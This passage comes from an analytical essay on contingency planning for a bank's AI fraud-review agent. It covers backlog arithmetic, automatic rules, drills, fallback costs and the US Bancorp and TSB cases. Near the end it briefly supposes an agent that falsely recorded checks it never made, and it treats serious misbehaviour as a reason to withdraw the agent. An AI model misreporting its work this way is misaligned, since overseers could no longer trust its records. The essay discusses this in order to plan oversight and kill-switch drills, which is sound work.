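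Because alerts also arrive at weekends, keeping 45 people on duty every day takes about 63 employees, and keeping 60 on duty takes about 84. Other departments may have to do without those 84 people for two months.

When people work can matter as much as how many there are. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated fraud review on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. With analysts' hours spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts under one policy expired before review. Scheduling the same hours to match when alerts arrived cut this to 2%.

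On Pix, a bank can hold a suspicious payment for only 30 minutes by day and 60 at night before it goes through, so alerts expire. A roster that takes five days to fill would be little help, and the bank would need to set its tolerance as a number of unreviewed payments rather than the length of a queue.

### What the rules let through

These rules might release payments under £200 to familiar payees, as the first bank's rule does. Schmiemann's *Fraud alert backlogs* recommends closing low-risk alerts automatically, although the consultancy that published it has a commercial interest in such projects.

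Suppose 1% of the payments the rules release are fraudulent, averaging £150 each. The bank would lose about £5,000 a day, or £300,000 over 60 days. That is a modest price for letting investigators focus on the riskier alerts. But the 1% comes from past alerts, and criminals may learn what the rules allow and push the rate up. The bank won't notice the rise unless someone checks the released payments.

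*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts from its money-laundering monitoring from 2009 to 2014, based on how many staff it had. When the bank investigated samples of transactions outside the caps, it regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% of them as suspicious, and in some tests as many as 80%. It ended the tests instead of hiring more people, and hid the caps from the OCC. Its parent company agreed to pay a $528 million penalty.

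The plan's rules also fit the work to the staff available, so the bank needs to treat them very differently, by telling its supervisor about them, giving them an end date and continuing to sample alerts. Each day it could pick 100 of the 3,300 low-risk alerts at random for an investigator to review. If 1% are frauds, the investigators should find about seven a week. If they find fourteen, that is unlikely to be chance, and the bank should tighten the rules.

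Sampling uses some of the bank's scarce capacity. With 100 extra reviews a day, the backlog peaks at 5,000 and takes about 11 days instead of eight to clear after the retrained staff join. The bank would stay well inside its limit, so the sampling seems worth the delay.

A bank could also require stronger grounds for an alert as the queue grows. Zeimarani and colleagues compared this kind of adjustable threshold with a fixed one when only half the usual analysts were available. Under the fixed threshold, 77% of alerts expired unreviewed, compared with 12% under the adjustable one. Total losses were about the same, at just under a third of the money at stake, but the adjustable threshold stopped 40% of the money before it left the victim's account, compared with 24% for the fixed one. The fixed threshold made up the difference by catching stolen money as criminals moved it on, which works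 only if other banks apply the same policy. With a full team, the fixed threshold did better. An adjustable threshold therefore looks most useful during a staff shortage, and it is similar enough to U.S. Bank's caps to need the same openness and sampling.

### Which drill results would sink the plan

Galletti and Goldman, in *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, question whether banks could run their documented manual processes at scale with the staff and skills they have today. At the imaginary bank, the backlog calculation rests on four figures, and the bank can work out how wrong each could be before the queue never clears:

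| Assumption | In the plan | How the bank checks it | The backlog never clears if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts each practised investigator clears | 40 a day | Fifteen investigators work on raw alerts for a week | 28 or fewer |
| Alerts each retrained person clears | 24 a day | Ten reserve staff, chosen at random, take the course and then review old alerts | 15 or fewer |
| Alerts the rules handle | 3,300 a day | Engineers run the rules on last year's alerts | 2,760 or fewer |
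| Alerts that arrive | 6,000 a day | Analysts recalculate the backlog using past surges | 7,200 or more |

The plan can't absorb several small shortfalls at once, even though each margin looks comfortable on its own. Suppose every figure is 10% worse than expected, so that people work 10% more slowly, 10% more alerts arrive, and the rules handle 49.5% of them instead of 55%. People then receive 3,333 alerts a day and can clear only 2,916, even after the retrained staff join. The backlog passes 10,000 on the ninth day. A bank might have accepted all four results if it had tested each assumption separately.

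The bank should therefore enter all its drill results into the formula together. The plan is not credible if, from day six, people receive more alerts each day than they can clear, because the backlog will then grow until another system arrives. It is also not credible if the backlog passes 10,000 before the retrained staff can start.

The trainers should hide known frauds among the drill alerts to test accuracy as well as speed. If a retrained person clears 24 alerts but misses half the frauds, the bank has little reason to count those alerts as reviewed. The drill should also use the emergency copy of the data and the reserve logins, because the 60 people can't clear alerts if they can't log in. Someone should also phone the duty manager at 3 a.m., without warning, to see how long a decision to stop the agent takes.

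A drill can't show how many alerts a real crisis would bring. Before its migration, TSB planned for fraud attacks to quadruple, but they peaked at 70 times the normal level, a figure Computer Weekly also reports from Slaughter and May's review. TSB chief Paul Pester said criminals had exploited the uncertainty. At times TSB could answer only one in ten calls about fraud, according to ITV's *TSB chief Paul Pester admits over 1,000 accounts hit by fraud* (2018). About 1,300 customers had money taken from their accounts.

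An increase on that scale is unlikely, because TSB's troubles were front-page news, whereas customers might hardly notice that a fraud agent had been withdrawn. But if alerts only doubled from the first day, the imaginary bank's backlog would still pass its limit on day three, even with the rules.

The attack on TSB began about two weeks after the migration. In this plan, that would be just as the backlog clears and managers want to send the borrowed staff back. TSB then opened a separate fraud line, moved staff to it and tightened its defences, and Pester said waits fell from hours to minutes. The imaginary bank can set up such a line in advance. It should also keep the details of its rules out of its public announcements, because criminals will read the announcements too.

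### Warning signs and what to do about them

A plan that worked in January may fail by October because the agent has taken on more work or the staff have had less practice. The bank can agree in advance which signs matter and what decision each should trigger:

| Warning sign | At this bank | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time nears the tolerance | Retraining the reserve staff would take nine days, and the backlog would pass its limit after 11 | Rebuild capacity |
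| Staff get slower without the agent | Practised investigators average fewer than 36 alerts a day in the drill | Rebuild capacity |
| The agent's workload grows | It receives more than 6,600 alerts a day, or another department starts using it | Pause expansion |
| Written procedures fall behind | Staff have changed the prompt 20 times since they last updated the manual | Pause expansion |
| The bank stops testing | Managers have postponed two drills in a row | Pause expansion |
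| No replacement is good enough | Every rival agent fails the bank's tests | Rebuild capacity, or accept the risk openly |

Pausing expansion means giving the agent no new tasks, permissions or departments until the plan works again. It costs little and the bank can do it the same day, so it should happen automatically unless a senior manager overrides it. Rebuilding capacity takes longer. The bank can hire investigators, give the existing ones more practice or reduce the number of alerts.

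Sometimes rebuilding would cost more than the risk justifies. The bank can then accept the risk, but a named executive should sign a statement of how much the bank could lose, why it is not fixing the problem and when it will reconsider. The board and the supervisor should both see the statement. U.S. Bank secretly accepted a similar risk when it capped the number of alerts from its transaction-monitoring system. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, later penalised one of the bank's officials personally. Two of his subordinates had told him that the caps made the system inadequate.

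### When the fallback pays for itself

The fallback might cost the bank £4 million a year:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 30 investigators beyond the 33 needed for the agent's referrals, at £65,000 each | £1.95 million |
| The standby agent and its tests | £1.2 million |
| Data copies, logins and tools for manual work | £0.4 million |
| Drills, contract terms and outside review | £0.24 million |
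| Ten days' training a year for 84 reserve staff, at £250 a day | £0.21 million |
| Total | £4 million |

Suppose a forced withdrawal without a fallback would cost £1 million a day for 60 days in fraud, compensation and lost customers, and the fallback would avoid all of it. On average, the fallback would then save more than its yearly cost of £4 million if the yearly chance of a forced withdrawal is above about 6.7% (£4 million ÷ £60 million), or roughly one withdrawal every 15 years.

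A real fallback wouldn't avoid the whole loss. If it avoided £42 million, the chance would have to be above 9.5%. But the extra investigators are useful even if the bank never withdraws the agent, because they can recheck alerts the agent has closed and cover for short outages. If that work is worth £1 million a year, the threshold falls to about 7.1%.

There seem to be no public figures on how often banks have to withdraw an agent. The bank could start with a rough guess at the yearly chance of each cause, perhaps 2% for the provider's failure, 1% for a legal order, 2% for a security breach and 3% for serious misbehaviour. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is nearly 8%. That is above 7.1% but below 9.5%, so an honest manager could either approve or reject the full £4 million.

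The average loss can also be misleading, because a £60 million loss that a large bank could absorb might ruin a small one. A small bank may therefore sensibly pay for protection even when the loss is less likely. Banks in the UK and EU don't have an entirely free choice, because their supervisors expect exit plans for critical services whether or not the plans save money.

Some parts of the fallback are better value than others. The rules cost very little and handle 55% of the alerts. With the rules but no reserve staff, the backlog would pass its limit after 11 days. Training the reserve costs £210,000 a year and would make the backlog shrink instead. A bank that can't justify £4 million could start with these two measures.

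### Idle staff, worse decisions and cheaper rivals

The agent can still save the bank money after it pays for a fallback, including 30 investigators whom the agent has made unnecessary. Without the agent, the bank would need 150 people on duty to review 6,000 alerts a day, which means about 210 employees and a wage bill of £13.65 million a year. With the agent, it needs only 33 investigators, at a cost of about £2.1 million. If the agent costs another £2 million, the bank saves about £9.5 million a year before the fallback and £5.5 million after it, so the fallback uses up about two-fifths of the saving. A bank without an agent would probably raise fewer alerts, so the true saving in wages is smaller, and part of the benefit is the extra fraud the agent catches. If a bank finds an agent worth buying only without a fallback, it is assuming that it will never have to withdraw the agent.

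In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, an executive who sells AI agents for this work argues that "a human analyst cannot scale beyond a certain point". This is a good argument against keeping 210 investigators, but a weaker one against keeping 63 and having rules ready for the simpler alerts.

A more serious objection is that people may do worse than a flawed agent. Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that when analysts reviewed payments that criminals had tricked customers into making, they would stop only 55% of them. With a full team and a fixed threshold, the simulated analysts also accounted for 361 of the 404 legitimate payments wrongly refused. The researchers had no public data on how accurate or fast real analysts are, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

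Whether people or the agent do better depends partly on what each kind of mistake costs. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which studies how models and people can share fraud reviews, uses the ratio between the cost of refusing a legitimate customer and the cost of missing a fraud. Suppose that in 1,000 alerts, a faulty agent misses eight frauds and blocks ten good payments, while people miss five frauds and block 40 good payments. People catch three more frauds but block 30 more good payments, so they are the better choice only if a missed fraud costs more than ten times as much as a wrongful block. If a wrongful block costs £50, the average missed fraud would have to cost more than £500.

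This comparison helps only if the agent is merely performing poorly. After falsified records or a stolen login, its past error rate is a weak predictor of what it will do next.

Rivals may also refuse to bear the cost. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that US regulators now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in every routine bank examination. This puts some pressure on every bank, but answering questions is much cheaper than keeping a fallback. If the chance of a forced withdrawal is 6.7% a year, a rival with no fallback has an even chance of not needing one for ten years. It would save £40 million and look better managed the whole time. The market is therefore unlikely to reward the careful bank soon enough to matter to its managers, which is the best argument for rules that apply to every bank.

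Banks could also share some of the expense, for instance by testing a standby agent together. Sharing reserve staff would work less well, because if a common provider failed, every bank would need them in the same week.

### When a second system is the better fallback

Reverting to manual work is of little use if the work can't wait. On a system like Pix, only another automated system could review thousands of alerts in time. A second system is also better when the organisation can't reduce the amount of work, as with customers' phone calls, or when each decision affects the next, as in scheduling airline crews.

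The standby agent doesn't have to do everything. At the imaginary bank, if it could take 900 of the 2,700 alerts that remain each day after the rules are applied, the practised investigators would clear the other 1,800 and no backlog would form. The bank would need the reserve staff only if something else went wrong.

The bank can rely on the standby agent from the first day only if it has recent results from its own tests and a contract that reserves enough computing capacity. The agent should also run on a different model and avoid the first provider's cloud region and login service. If it meets these conditions, it is the better fallback for an outage, an insolvency or a price dispute, because it can handle more work than people can and doesn't need five days of retraining.

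If the bank is withdrawing its agent because of suspected misbehaviour, it should first hand the work to people and rules, even though they are slower. Meanwhile, the bank can test the standby agent for the fault it found in the first, using cases that its investigators have decided themselves. For example, if the first agent recorded checks it never made, the investigators can compare the standby agent's records with the payment system's logs before letting it close any alerts.
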